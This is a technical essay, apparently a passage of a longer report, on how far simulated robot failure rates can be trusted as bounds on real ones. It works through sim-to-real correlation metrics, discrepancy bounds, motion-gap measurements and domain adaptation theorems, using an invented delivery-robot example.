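- The Pearson correlation, r, is 1 if the simulated and real success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line.
- The Spearman correlation, ρ, is the same calculation applied to the policies' ranks.
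- The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how costly the ranking errors are. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference in success between that policy and any policy that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it. It then averages these differences over all policies.

Suppose three policies succeed 60%, 50% and 20% of the time in reality. A simulator that ranks the best two in the wrong order has ρ = 0.5, and so does one that ranks the worst two in the wrong order. The MMRV is 0.067 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, because it penalizes a misranking more when the real success rates are further apart.

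Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) proposed the MMRV in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, which introduced SIMPLER, the simulator for which Gao and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.924. They replayed recorded arm movements in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated arm until it moved like the real one. They also pasted real photographs behind the simulated objects, but did not try to copy the real workplace exactly. Over about 1,500 runs, policies that did better on the real robots generally did better in SIMPLER. Li, Hsu and colleagues state that they aim to get relative performance right and do not expect simulated runs to reproduce real ones one for one.

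SIMPLER did less well in a later comparison. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five newer policies on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. (VLA stands for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.) The tests varied the lighting and image quality, the layout of objects, the wording of the instruction, or the objects themselves. The average rank correlation with reality was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for the simulator VLA-Arena and 0.70 for the simulator REALM. The policies and tasks differed from those in the original SIMPLER experiments, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it does show that a correlation measured on one set of policies may not hold for another.

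The averages combine situations with very different results. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in the same order as the real runs when the wording of the instruction changed, and had a rank correlation of zero when the lighting or image quality changed. But a random ranking of five policies would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more on a single kind of change about 12% of the time. The real ranking is uncertain too, because the 1,115 real runs come to about 56 per policy for each kind of change. At a success rate near 50%, that gives a standard error of almost 7 percentage points.

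The same study raised REALM's rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875 by briefly training the policies on data from the simulator. This may make the comparison fairer, since a policy trained on real images can fail in a simulator merely because the simulated images look unfamiliar. But the training also changes the policy, so unless the real robot runs the retrained version too, the comparison is between two different policies.

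### Predicting the success rate itself

Results from *SimFoundry* (2026), a system that builds simulated scenes automatically, show how far off the success rates can be when the ranking is right. In a task that involved stacking dishware, three policies had these success rates:

| Policy | Real | Simulated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100% | 34% | 66 points |
| π0.5 | 100% | 64% | 36 points |
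| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% | 40 points |

The correlation is 0.883 and the MMRV is zero, but the simulated rates are on average 47 points too low. In a second task, storing a marker pen, the correlation is 0.915 and the average error is about 39 points. Adding the same amount to every simulated rate, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the correlation unchanged, so a high correlation does not limit how far the simulated rates can be from the real ones.

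*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) compared simulated and real success rates as policies trained, using a simulator that reconstructs real scenes and models soft objects such as toys and rope. In a toy-packing task, one policy's real success rate peaked after 5,000 training steps and had dropped sharply by 7,000, and its simulated rate did the same. For some other policies, the two rates differed but followed the same trend. The paper attributes the differences partly to remaining errors in appearance and physics, and partly to having only 16 to 27 runs per version. A developer could use this simulator to decide when to stop training, but would still need real trials to measure the success rate.

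Pooling several tasks can make even a simulator's ranking of policies look more accurate than it is. *H2RBench* (2026), for example, computes its correlations over 16 combinations of method and task. Two policies might really succeed 90% and 80% of the time on an easy task, and 20% and 10% of the time on a hard one. If the simulator swaps the two rates in each task, it picks the wrong policy both times, but the correlation over the four points is 0.96. The correlation is high mostly because the simulator correctly shows that one task is harder than the other.

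### Video world models as evaluators

Some of the highest reported correlations now come from learned video models, although Yin and colleagues found that such models tend to predict success where the real robot fails. *ProWorld* (2026) generates several camera views and the robot's joint positions after each action, and feeds them back to the policy. Over three policies and four tasks, its success rates correlated at 0.95 with the real ones. The researchers trained it to reproduce failed actions so that it would not overestimate the policy. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that earlier models often showed a completed task after the robot had missed its grasp. Such false safes matter most for policies that fail often.

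*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) uses pairs of actions, one that succeeded and one that failed, to measure whether a world model's prediction for the failed action is closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. The researchers warn that a better average on this measure doesn't prove that the generated video has become more accurate.

What a video model's correlation means depends on the experiment behind it:

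| Model | Result | Compared with | How the test worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProWorld | r = 0.95 | Real robots | The policy reacted to the generated images |
| HF-WM | r = 0.983 | Real robots | The model received the policy's actions in advance |
| RoboScape | r = 0.953 | Another simulator | One kind of policy, saved at different stages of training |
| DreamTrue | Average error of 7 points | Another simulator | The model received the policies' actions in advance |

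HF-WM, introduced in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), has the highest correlation. Six policies were run in the same 90 sessions. The model predicted each outcome as a video from the first image and the sequence of actions, and GPT-5 judged from the video whether the task had succeeded. This tests whether the model can predict the result of known actions, but not whether the policy would choose the same actions when it sees generated images.

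*RoboScape* (2025) and DreamTrue used conventional simulators in place of reality, so their figures show only that one simulator can imitate another. RoboScape's task was also simple, and its data points ranged from early versions of the policy to fully trained ones, a wide range that makes a high correlation easier to reach. DreamTrue's average bias was only 0.42 points across 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty, even though its typical error was 7 points, because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

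Comparing how policies fail, as well as how often, is one check on such cancellation. Yin and colleagues sorted several policies' real and predicted failures by type and found that the proportions broadly matched. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) similarly treats policy ranking, success rate and the pattern of risks as separate properties an evaluator should preserve. The evidence is strongest for ranking. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that predicted success rates do not always match real ones, and recommends the models mainly for comparing policies during development.

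### What a realism percentage means

Developers sometimes describe a simulator's realism with a single percentage. Suppose the supplier of the delivery robot's simulator advertises it as "99% realistic". This could mean that 99% of simulated sensor readings fall within some tolerance, that the simulated and real traffic mixtures overlap by 99%, or that the simulated and real success rates of several policies have a correlation of 0.99. None of these limits how far the simulated failure rate can be from the real one.

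The 99% figure would be most useful if it meant that 99% of paired tests had the same outcome. The discrepancy is the share of false safes minus the share of false alarms, so it can't be larger than the share of pairs that disagree, which is 1% here. The real failure rate could then be as high as 0.0101, about 100 times the simulated rate. To support a target of 0.001, the agreement would have to be at least 99.91%, and the company would need thousands of pairs to establish that.

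It also matters which real data the supplier used. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 94% of the studies they reviewed report some form of validation or measurement, so a comparison alone is little reason to trust a simulator. They record the real data used to build a simulator separately from the data used to check it. A match with the data used to build the simulator is weak evidence that it is accurate, as with TeraSim's tuned drivers.

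Finally, the overall agreement percentage depends on the mix of situations tested. Suppose the simulator always gives the right outcome in ordinary crossings, but only half the time when a parked van blocks the view. If vans appear in 1% of the paired tests, the overall agreement is 99.5%. If all the errors are false safes, the real failure rate is about 0.0051, more than 50 times the simulated rate. The company should ask the supplier for the four counts in each kind of situation and the number of real runs they are based on.

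## Adding a measured discrepancy to the simulated rate

If a developer knows that the discrepancy is at most some number α, a bound on the real failure rate follows directly:

p_real ≤ p_sim + α.

The developer doesn't know p_sim exactly, so in practice they use an upper confidence bound from the simulated runs instead. For the invented delivery robot, this gives 0.00012 + α. This sum is an upper bound on the real failure rate, with the same 95% confidence as the simulated bound, provided that α is a limit on the discrepancy, but such an α is hard to find.

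### When α is an assumption

Vincent and colleagues prove a finite-sample version of this bound. They measure how far reality departs from the simulator by comparing the distributions of a cost, such as the distance from a target. For every cost level, they subtract the share of real runs at or below that level from the share of simulated runs, and they require the largest difference to be no more than α. If the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, this difference is the real failure rate minus the simulated one.

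For other measures, adding α to the simulated result is not enough. Suppose the company wants a bound on how hard the robot makes others brake that holds in 99% of crossings. With α = 0.005, it has to use the bound that holds in 99.5% of simulated crossings. With α = 0.01 or more, the simulation gives no bound, because the real robot could make others brake harder than any simulated level in 1% of crossings.

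The paper offers no way to measure α, and says that specifying it "may be challenging". It does show what happens to a developer who leaves α out. Suppose the delivery robot's simulated failure rate is 0.0001 and its real rate is 0.00015. The company computes a 95% upper confidence bound from its simulated runs and presents it as a bound on the real rate. Vincent and colleagues' formula gives the probability that this claim is true:

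| Simulated crossings | Confidence claimed | Actual confidence for the real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 95% | 67% |
| 1,000,000 | 95% | under 1% |

With 10,000 simulated crossings, the bound is always above the real rate, because even a run with no failures gives a bound of 0.0003. With a million, the bound is usually close to 0.00012, which is below the real rate. So more simulation makes the claim less reliable if the company ignores the discrepancy. Vincent and colleagues recommend keeping the precise bound and adding α to it instead of relying on a loose bound to cover the error.

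They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot by changing how much its starting position varied. Bounds that included α kept their stated confidence whenever the failure rate rose by no more than α. The "real" robot was the same simulator with a different setting, so the test confirms the formula but does not show how large α is for any physical robot.

### Testing whether the two rates agree

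Zhao and colleagues propose a measure of agreement between simulated and real failure rates, which they call risk estimation fidelity. A simulator passes if its estimated failure rate is within a chosen tolerance of the real estimate with a chosen probability. Their worked example uses a tolerance of 0.02 and a probability of 95%.

The example starts with the near-miss rates from the first section, 0.034 in 500 road scenarios and 0.0225 in 2,000 simulated ones. Zhao and colleagues treat the difference as normally distributed around 0.0115, which gives an 83% probability that it is within 0.02. The simulator fails, so the developer first adds runs and then improves the simulator:

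| Stage | Simulated near-misses | Simulated rate | Probability of being within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 45 of 2,000 | 0.0225 | 83% |
| More runs | 102 of 4,000 | 0.0255 | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 58 of 2,000 | 0.029 | just over 95% |

Most of the gain in the second row comes from the new count, which happens to give a simulated rate closer to the real one. If the simulated rate had stayed at 0.0225, doubling the runs would have raised the probability only to 84%.

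The improved simulator passes, and the developer runs it on 50,000 scenarios. These produce 1,415 near-misses, a rate of 0.0283 with a 95% interval from about 0.027 to 0.030. That interval applies only to the simulated rate. To bound the real rate, the developer has to add the tolerance of 0.02, which gives at most about 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. The 500 road scenarios alone give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.051, so the 50,000 simulated ones lower the bound by almost nothing.

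The number of road scenarios also limits how small the tolerance can be. Even if the two estimates were identical and simulation were unlimited, the simulator could not pass with a tolerance below about 0.016. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator can pass because it shares an inaccuracy with a small real sample. They say that trusting it more widely requires separate evidence about its physical models and how its developers built it, but leave the method for combining that evidence to future work.

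The test works poorly when failures are rare. The delivery robot's estimated failure rates are 0.0001 in simulation and zero on the street. They differ by much less than 0.02, so the simulator would pass easily. Passing would support a claim that the real rate is at most 0.0201, which is more than three times the bound of 0.006 from the 500 real crossings alone.

The company's target allows a tolerance of only 0.00088. A relative tolerance, such as a real rate of at most three times the simulated one, would at least shrink with the simulated rate. Zhao and colleagues note that relative error often matters more in safety cases. But checking a ratio requires some real failures, and the company has none.

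### Why the simulated rate cancels out

There is a deeper problem with measuring α on the policy whose failure rate the developer wants to bound. Suppose the company takes the upper confidence bound from its 500 real crossings, written p̄_real, and subtracts the simulated rate to get α. Adding α to the simulated rate gives

p_sim + (p̄_real − p_sim) = p̄_real.

The simulated rate cancels out, leaving only the real data, so the result would be the same whether the simulated robot failed half its crossings or none.

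The calculation makes the bound slightly worse because the simulated rate is an estimate. To be safe, the company has to subtract a low estimate of that rate (0.000084) and then add a high one (0.000118). The final bound is about 0.00601, compared with 0.00597 from the street crossings alone. A different calculation, which pairs each real run with a simulated copy, can reduce the sampling error.

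The additive bound is therefore useful only if α comes from somewhere else, such as an earlier policy, other situations or separate measurements of the robot's components. Using any of these sources requires a reason to believe that α still applies.

### Carrying α over from earlier policies

Suppose an earlier version of the company's policy failed 30 times in 200,000 real street crossings and 100 times in a million simulated ones. The upper confidence bound on its real failure rate is about 0.0002, which makes α about 0.00012. A new version fails 60 times in a million simulated crossings, which gives an upper bound of about 0.000074 on its simulated rate. If α also applies to the new version, its real failure rate is at most about 0.0002, and the company can calculate this before the new version makes any real crossings. Supporting that figure directly would take about 15,000 real crossings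 without a failure.

But the new version may have learned to edge out in front of cars, a behavior that added 0.001 to the real rate in the earlier example. Its true rate would then be about 0.00106, five times the claimed bound.

Measuring the discrepancy for more earlier policies helps only if the new policy resembles them. Suppose the company knew the discrepancy for 19 earlier versions. If the new version were a random draw from the same population, there would be a 5% chance that its discrepancy was larger than all 19. That figure doesn't apply to a policy that has learned to exploit the simulator, because such a policy isn't a random draw. Past discrepancies are a better guide when the new version differs by a small change that engineers can isolate, such as a new rule for when to turn back, especially if the remaining failures happen in the same situations and for the same reasons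 as before.

### Carrying α over to other situations

The discrepancy can also change with the surroundings. In the tests of a four-legged robot described earlier, Akella and colleagues measured the gap in a laboratory, on grass, on sand and on a stone ramp. They scored how well the robot kept to a commanded speed, and a positive score meant that it met the requirements. Their bound is like the additive one but applies to the score, so the worst real score is at least the worst simulated score minus the largest gap.

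The worst simulated score was 0.014, a narrow pass. The largest gap between simulation and reality was 0.105 in the laboratory and 0.127 on the ramp, so applying the laboratory figure to the ramp would have underestimated the gap there. In the laboratory, the lower bound was 0.014 − 0.105 = −0.091, which allows for failure. The robot did fail, with a worst score of −0.045.

Akella and colleagues think the robot probably failed in the laboratory because its battery was losing charge, which weakened the motors. If so, the gap can change within an afternoon in the same room. The bound correctly indicated that the robot might fail in reality despite passing in simulation, but it could not have been used to certify the robot, because the gap was more than seven times the simulated margin.

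### Measuring the gap in the motion

The same three researchers also looked at smaller pieces of behaviour. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, compare the robot's motion with a model's prediction over a single short step:

1. Drive the robot to a random position and give it a random command.
2. Record its position and heading one step later, and measure how far they are from the model's prediction.
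3. Repeat this N times and keep the largest difference, Λ.

In the model, the robot moves forward and turns exactly as commanded. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, a new step drawn in the same way will differ from the model's prediction by at most Λ with probability at least 1 − ε. This guarantee fails only if all N samples miss the largest ε share of differences, which has probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. By the rule of three, 95% confidence takes about 3/ε samples when ε is small. For ε = 0.05, the exact number is 59.

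The researchers took 600 samples on small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech, enough to cover 99.5% of steps. They took 100 on a four-legged robot, enough to cover 97%. They collected 2,400 measurements on the wheeled robots in all, and the largest difference among the first 600 was, as expected, above the 99.5% cutoff for the full set.

The researchers then included this gap in the simulation by adding a random error no larger than Λ to the robot's predicted motion at every step. They ran controllers in this noisier simulation, with random layouts of obstacles and goals, until they found one for each robot that should succeed in at least 99% of layouts, with 95% confidence. They tried at least ten sets of controllers, which would normally require a correction for selection, but 20,000 further simulated runs supported the result for the final controllers.

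On hardware, the wheeled robots succeeded in all 40 random tests and the four-legged robot in all 10, with no tuning on the real machines. The upper confidence bounds on their failure rates are about 7% and 26%, so the results are consistent with the 1% predicted in simulation, but the tests are too few to confirm it.

This approach largely avoids the cancellation problem. Every step gives a measurement, so the researchers learn something even when the robot doesn't fail. They also don't have to measure the gap again for each controller, as long as the sampled positions and commands are representative of those it will produce.

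### What the motion guarantee leaves out

This sampling condition is hard to meet because the samples must be independent and come from a fixed distribution, whereas in use the controller chooses the commands. Random commands on a flat floor will rarely include an emergency stop with one wheel on a kerb, which a delivery robot may need to make. Akella and colleagues expect the right way to sample to differ between robots and see this as an area for future work.

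The guarantee also covers one step at a time, while the simulated tests lasted up to 200 steps. If 0.5% of steps exceed the gap, a run of 200 steps will contain one such step on average. If these steps occur independently, 37% of runs will have no step that exceeds the gap. To keep at least 99% of runs within the gap, ε would have to be 0.00005, which requires about 60,000 samples instead of 600.

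A third weakness is that the simulated errors are random and tend to cancel out, while real errors may all go the same way. Suppose the delivery robot's position error is at most 1 cm per step, and a crossing takes 50 steps. Random errors between −1 and +1 cm would typically add up to about 4 cm. A misaligned wheel that pulls the robot 1 cm to the left at every step would put it 50 cm off course. Both cases are within the measured gap, but the simulation almost never produces the second.

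### Gaps that vary with the robot's state

A single number for the gap can also be too cautious, because one bad situation raises it everywhere. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) replaces it with a function of the robot's state and command. The gap it describes is between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator that includes random effects. The paper assumes that the detailed simulator is close to reality and leaves measuring the gap on real robots to future work.

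To find the function, they cover the possible states with a fine grid. At each grid point, they run the detailed simulator 1,000 times for every command, average the outcomes and subtract the model's prediction. They then fit a function that lies above all these differences, and add one margin for the states between grid points and another for the error in the averages.

For the first margin, Sangeerth and colleagues assume Lipschitz continuity, which means that a small change in the state can change the next state only by a limited amount. The assumption is reasonable on a flat floor but not at a kerb, where moving a wheel by a centimetre can make it drop off the pavement.

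They design the controller to reach its goal for any error within the function's limits. This is stricter than drawing random errors, as Akella and colleagues did, and it covers the misaligned wheel if its error stays within those limits. In one test, a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller from their previous method, which ignored randomness in the simulator, crashed in 44 of 1,000 runs, while the new one never crashed. All of these runs began from the same position, so they support a low crash rate from there but are little evidence about other starting positions.

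The paper states a guarantee of 95.95% for the TurtleBot, but it applies only to the average path. If half the runs pass a metre too far to the left and the other half pass a metre too far to the right, the average path has no error. The proof also bounds the error at each grid point separately, without adding up the chances of an error across all the points. A path passes through many states, so the guarantee for a whole path is weaker than 95.95%.

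The method would be hard to apply to a physical robot because it needs so much data. The TurtleBot had 441 possible commands, so a single grid point required 441,000 short runs. Collecting the data took 8.7 hours in simulation, even though the robot's state has only three variables.

### From a motion gap back to a failure rate

A motion gap leads back to the additive bound. Let p_gap be the failure rate in simulation when the errors can take any value within the measured gap, and let T be the number of steps in a run. A real run can fail in a way that this simulation doesn't cover only if at least one step exceeds the gap, so

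p_real ≤ p_gap + T·ε.

Here T·ε takes the place of α. For the wheeled robots, T·ε would be 200 × 0.005 = 1, so the bound is useless even before allowing for the difference between random and worst-case errors. The 40 successful runs are therefore better evidence about the real failure rate than the two guarantees combined.

Suppose the company wants to show that the delivery robot's failure rate is below 0.001, and allows 0.0002 for failures within the gap, 0.0004 for unusual motion by the robot and 0.0004 for unusual behaviour by drivers. With 50 steps per crossing, the allowance for the robot's motion requires ε = 0.000008, or about 375,000 sampled steps. At 30 seconds per sample, the robot would have to drive for over 3,000 hours, although it could do so on a closed track without endangering anyone.

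The company can do the same for drivers by recording how much later they brake than the simulated drivers. If it films 59 drivers, it can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of drivers like them brake no later than the latest one it filmed. Up to 5% could brake later than that, or not at all. To reduce that share to 0.04%, it would have to film about 7,500 drivers.

If drivers behave differently around a robot, the company has to film them during real crossings. The 7,500 crossings this takes are two and a half times the 3,000 failure-free crossings that would directly support a failure rate of 0.001. The extra work is worthwhile only if the company can reuse the measurements for later versions of the policy, and it can't reuse them for a version that drivers react to differently.

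## Domain adaptation bounds read as bounds on real failure rates

The additive bound requires a limit on the discrepancy, and that limit can't be derived from the failures the bound is supposed to predict. One option, from the branch of machine learning theory called domain adaptation, is to derive it from a measured difference between the simulator and reality. Domain adaptation studies systems that learn where correct answers are plentiful and then have to perform where they are scarce, such as a spam filter that learns from one group of users and then sorts a new user's e-mail. Simulation fits this pattern because a simulator reports the outcome of every run, while each real outcome takes a real trial.

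### The theorem of Ben-David and colleagues

The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers, meaning rules that answer yes or no. For every classifier h in a chosen family,

real error of h ≤ simulated error of h + ½d + λ.

The term ½d is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the two disagree with each other in simulation and how often they do in reality. The last term, λ, is the sum of simulated and real errors for the best joint classifier, the one in the family that makes this sum smallest.

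A driving policy's failure rate equals the error rate of a yes-or-no classifier that always predicts "this crossing will go well." That classifier is wrong exactly when the robot fails, so its error is p_sim in simulation and p_real in the real world. The family consists of rules that predict whether the robot will fail from a description of the crossing, and the theorem becomes p_real ≤ p_sim + ½d + λ.

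| Term | Meaning for the simulator | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| p_sim | How often the policy fails in simulation | Simulated runs |
| ½d | How differently the family's rules can behave on simulated and real situations | Recordings of real situations, without outcomes |
| λ | How badly the best single rule predicts failures in both worlds | Real outcomes, including failures |

The middle term is attractive because the company in the invented delivery-robot example could collect the data for it by filming thousands of crossings, without sending the robot across. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a simpler version of the divergence by training a classifier to tell recordings from the two domains apart. If the best classifier mislabels 45% of the simulated recordings and 45% of the real ones, half the divergence is 1 − 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.1. The company's target of 0.001 leaves room for only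 0.00088, so the best classifier would have to mislabel at least 49.956% of each, which is close to guessing. Training may also miss the best classifier, and the estimate would then be too low to guarantee a valid bound.

The theorem adds an allowance for the finite number of recordings. This allowance grows with the family's flexibility, measured by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 1, the company would need about a billion recordings from each world to reduce the allowance to 0.00088. Ben-David and colleagues used a family with a VC dimension of 1,601 in their experiments, and the allowance for that family would still be 0.86 with a million recordings from each world.

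The company can't measure λ by filming more, because λ depends on real outcomes. The rule that always predicts success has a combined error of p_sim + p_real, which shows only that λ is at most this sum. Putting the sum into the theorem bounds p_real by a quantity larger than p_real. Showing that a better rule has a real error below 0.001 would take about 3,000 real crossings without a wrong prediction, as many as the company would need without a simulator. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough real data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a classifier. In their experiments they assume that λ is negligible.

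Those experiments classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using reviews of one kind of product to help classify reviews of another. According to the paper, they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers. For two of the source categories, books and DVDs, the divergence term alone was well above 0.5, the error rate of a coin toss. The approximate bound still had a similar shape to the measured error, and training on more distant categories led to more mistakes. The bound was useful for deciding how much weight to give each source of training data, but that is a much weaker use than certifying an error rate.

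### The plain version with total variation distance

Without a family of classifiers, the theorem becomes simpler. The total variation distance, used earlier to compare mixtures of crossings, is also the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. "The robot fails" is one such event, so

p_real ≤ p_sim + TV,

where TV is the distance between the distributions of complete simulated and real runs, including their outcomes. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, a set of course slides, separates the two sources of error, adding the distance between the situations to the average difference between the outcomes that the two worlds assign to the same situation.

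In the example with the parked vans, the simulator got every outcome right but put a van in 1% of crossings instead of 4%. The total variation distance was 0.03, which gives a bound of 0.0301 on the real failure rate. The real rate was 0.00025, about 120 times lower. Even the 500 real crossings gave a tighter bound, 0.006. The bound from the distance is loose because the distance counts every difference in how often events occur, including the extra van crossings, most of which end safely. Ben-David and colleagues make the same objection and add that nobody can estimate this distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions.

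It can also greatly exaggerate small differences in physics. If a simulated robot always moves exactly 10.0 cm in a step and the real one always moves 10.1 cm, the two distributions have no outcome in common and their total variation distance is 1, the maximum. The Wasserstein distance avoids this by measuring how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, which here is 0.1 cm. But using it to bound failures requires the probability of failure to change gradually with position, and at a kerb it changes abruptly.

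### Differences that build up over a run

Simulators are usually easier to compare with reality one step at a time. Suppose that, from any state and after any action, the simulated and real distributions of the next state are within a total variation distance of ε. Adding up the differences over T steps gives

p_real ≤ p_sim + T·ε.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the bound is at least 1, so it rules out no failure rate. At ten steps a second, 1,000 steps is 100 seconds of driving.

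This sum overstates the damage, since it can count more than all of the probability as wrong. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track the overlap between the two distributions instead. The overlap starts at 1, and each step keeps at least a share 1 − ε of it. If failure is a state that the robot never leaves, the bound becomes

p_real ≤ p_sim + 1 − (1 − ε)^T,

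which is 0.63 above the simulated rate for the same 1,000 steps. It can't be improved without further information. Suppose the simulated robot never fails, while the real one has a 0.1% chance of hitting something at each step. The two worlds differ by 0.001 per step, and the real robot fails in 63% of runs.

The delivery robot's crossings are shorter, at 50 steps, but the same ε adds 0.049, about eight times the bound from the 500 real crossings. To keep the increase below 0.00088, the company would have to show that ε is at most 0.000018 in every state, including states the robot almost never reaches.

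Reinforcement learning has a version of this result, the simulation lemma, which limits how far a policy's total reward, discounted by a factor γ per step, can differ between a model and the real environment. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the model has the rewards right, the original lemma limits the difference to γε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.999 and ε = 0.001, that limit is 999, when the largest possible total is 1,000. Lobel and Parr's exact version gives about 500. Both limits are correct, but even the smaller one is half the largest possible total.

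Few developers know ε. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) assume that the difference per step has some limit, but not that anyone knows its value. They prove that the best policy in simulation can fall short of the best real one by an amount that depends on ε. In their experiment, a policy trained in simulation to push a puck with a robot arm failed in all six real trials. They also trained policies in simulation to explore, used them to gather varied data on the real robot, and learned a policy from that data that succeeded in all six trials. Six successes still allow a failure rate of up to 39% at 95% confidence, but the experiment shows that a simulator can be useful for training exploration policies even when its failure rates can't be trusted.

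### A version for small rates

Adding a distance suits common failures better than rare ones. If the simulated rate is 0.0001, a tiny additive term dominates the bound. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares distributions by ratios instead:

KL = Σ P_real(x) · ln(P_real(x) / P_sim(x)).

It is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit. Sorting runs into failures and passes can't increase it, so the two rates must satisfy

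p_real · ln(p_real / p_sim) + (1 − p_real) · ln((1 − p_real) / (1 − p_sim)) ≤ KL.

Suppose the simulated rate is 0.0001 and the KL divergence is 0.01. For a real rate of 0.0038, the first term is 0.0138 and the second is −0.0037. They add up to 0.0101, slightly over the limit of 0.01, so the largest real rate allowed is just under 0.0038, about 38 times the simulated rate. Pinsker's inequality, a standard conversion from KL divergence to total variation distance, would give a bound of 0.071, almost 19 times looser.

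A bound of 0.0038 is still above the company's target. Certifying a real rate of 0.001 would require a KL divergence of at most 0.0014, and the van example alone has a divergence of 0.026. The bound also depends on the order of the two distributions. If P_sim and P_real were swapped in the definition, a divergence of 0.01 would allow a real rate of about 0.0105.

### Density ratios and missing situations

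The strongest assumption gives the tightest bound. If no situation or outcome is more than R times as probable in reality as in the simulator, then neither is failure, and

p_real ≤ R · p_sim.

Importance sampling within the simulator uses the same kind of ratio as a weight. For the vans, the largest ratio is 4, so the bound is 0.0004:

| Measure of difference in the van example | Value | Upper bound on the real failure rate |
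|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.03 | 0.030 |
| KL divergence | 0.026 | 0.0077 |
| Largest density ratio | 4 | 0.0004 |
| None (500 real crossings without a failure) | – | 0.006 |

The actual rate is 0.00025, and only the density ratio gives a bound below the target of 0.001. The first three rows also assume that the company knows the frequencies exactly and that every simulated outcome is right. If the robot really fails behind 1% of vans instead of 0.5%, the ratio for the combination "van and failure" is 8, and the bound rises to 0.0008. The company can count vans from the kerb, but it can't find out that the failure rate behind them is twice as high without seeing real failures.

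*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes bounds that use the Rényi divergence to average powers of the ratio, so that a very large ratio in a few rare situations weakens the bound less. Averaging the squared ratio gives 0.0104 for the van example, which is worse than the KL bound, and higher powers move the result towards 0.0004.

The ratio has no finite limit if reality contains something that the simulator never produces. The remedy is to treat those situations separately. If they make up a share m of real crossings, and the robot might fail in all of them,

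p_real ≤ R · p_sim + m.

If 0.2% of real crossings involve something the simulator leaves out, such as a horse or a fallen power cable, the bound is 0.0024, and five-sixths of it comes from m. The company could estimate m by filming real crossings. To keep the total below 0.001 with R = 4, it needs m below 0.0006, and showing this takes about 5,000 recorded crossings that contain nothing new to the simulator. This is feasible because the robot doesn't have to be there, but someone must decide what counts as new, and they might class a cyclist carrying a ladder as an ordinary cyclist.

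### Impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines three common assumptions. For the robot, they would be that real situations resemble simulated ones, that one rule predicts failures well in both worlds, and that the same situation has the same outcome in both. The last is known as covariate shift. The paper proves that if either of the first two is missing, the remaining assumptions don't guarantee success for any method that sees no real outcomes.

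Suppose, to adapt an example from Redko and colleagues, that the simulator contains only cars travelling at odd speeds, such as 21 and 23 km/h, and the street has only cars at even speeds. The robot passes at every odd speed and fails at every even one. Covariate shift holds, because speed determines the outcome in the same way in both worlds. Rules with a single cut-off, such as "fails above 30 km/h", can barely separate the two sets of speeds, so the divergence is tiny. Yet the best rule learned in simulation predicts that the robot always passes, while on the street the robot always fails. No cut-off rule works in both worlds, so λ is large, and only real outcomes would reveal this.

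Nobody expects failures to alternate like this, but the problem can be hard even under very strong assumptions. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of samples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible situations grows. In one such case, the robot fails in half of the simulator's situations and passes in the other half, while reality contains only one of the halves. Reality is at most twice as likely as the simulator to produce any given situation, so R is 2. The company has to find out which half is real, and its only evidence is situations that appear in both its simulated and its real recordings.

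An error rate of 5% with 95% confidence requires at least √(0.8N) recordings in total, where N is the number of possible situations. If each feature has three levels, that is 217 recordings for ten features, about 53,000 for 20, and about 3 billion for 40. A single real crossing with a known outcome would settle the question.

### Assumptions that avoid the impossibility

One solution is to assume that similar situations have similar outcomes, which rules out the alternating speeds. Redko and colleagues report a guarantee under this assumption for a simple predictor that gives each real crossing the outcome of the most similar simulated one. The guarantee also requires covariate shift and a limit on the density ratio.

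Suppose a crossing is described by two numbers, such as the speed and distance of the nearest car, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. If crossings with different outcomes are always at least 0.1 apart and R is 4, the theorem requires about 93 trillion simulated crossings to guarantee an error below 10% with 95% confidence. Yet a regular 20 by 20 grid of 400 crossings would be enough, because every real crossing would lie within 0.04 of a simulated one and so have the same outcome. Because the theorem covers every distribution that fits its assumptions, its numbers are a poor guide to how much testing a particular robot needs.

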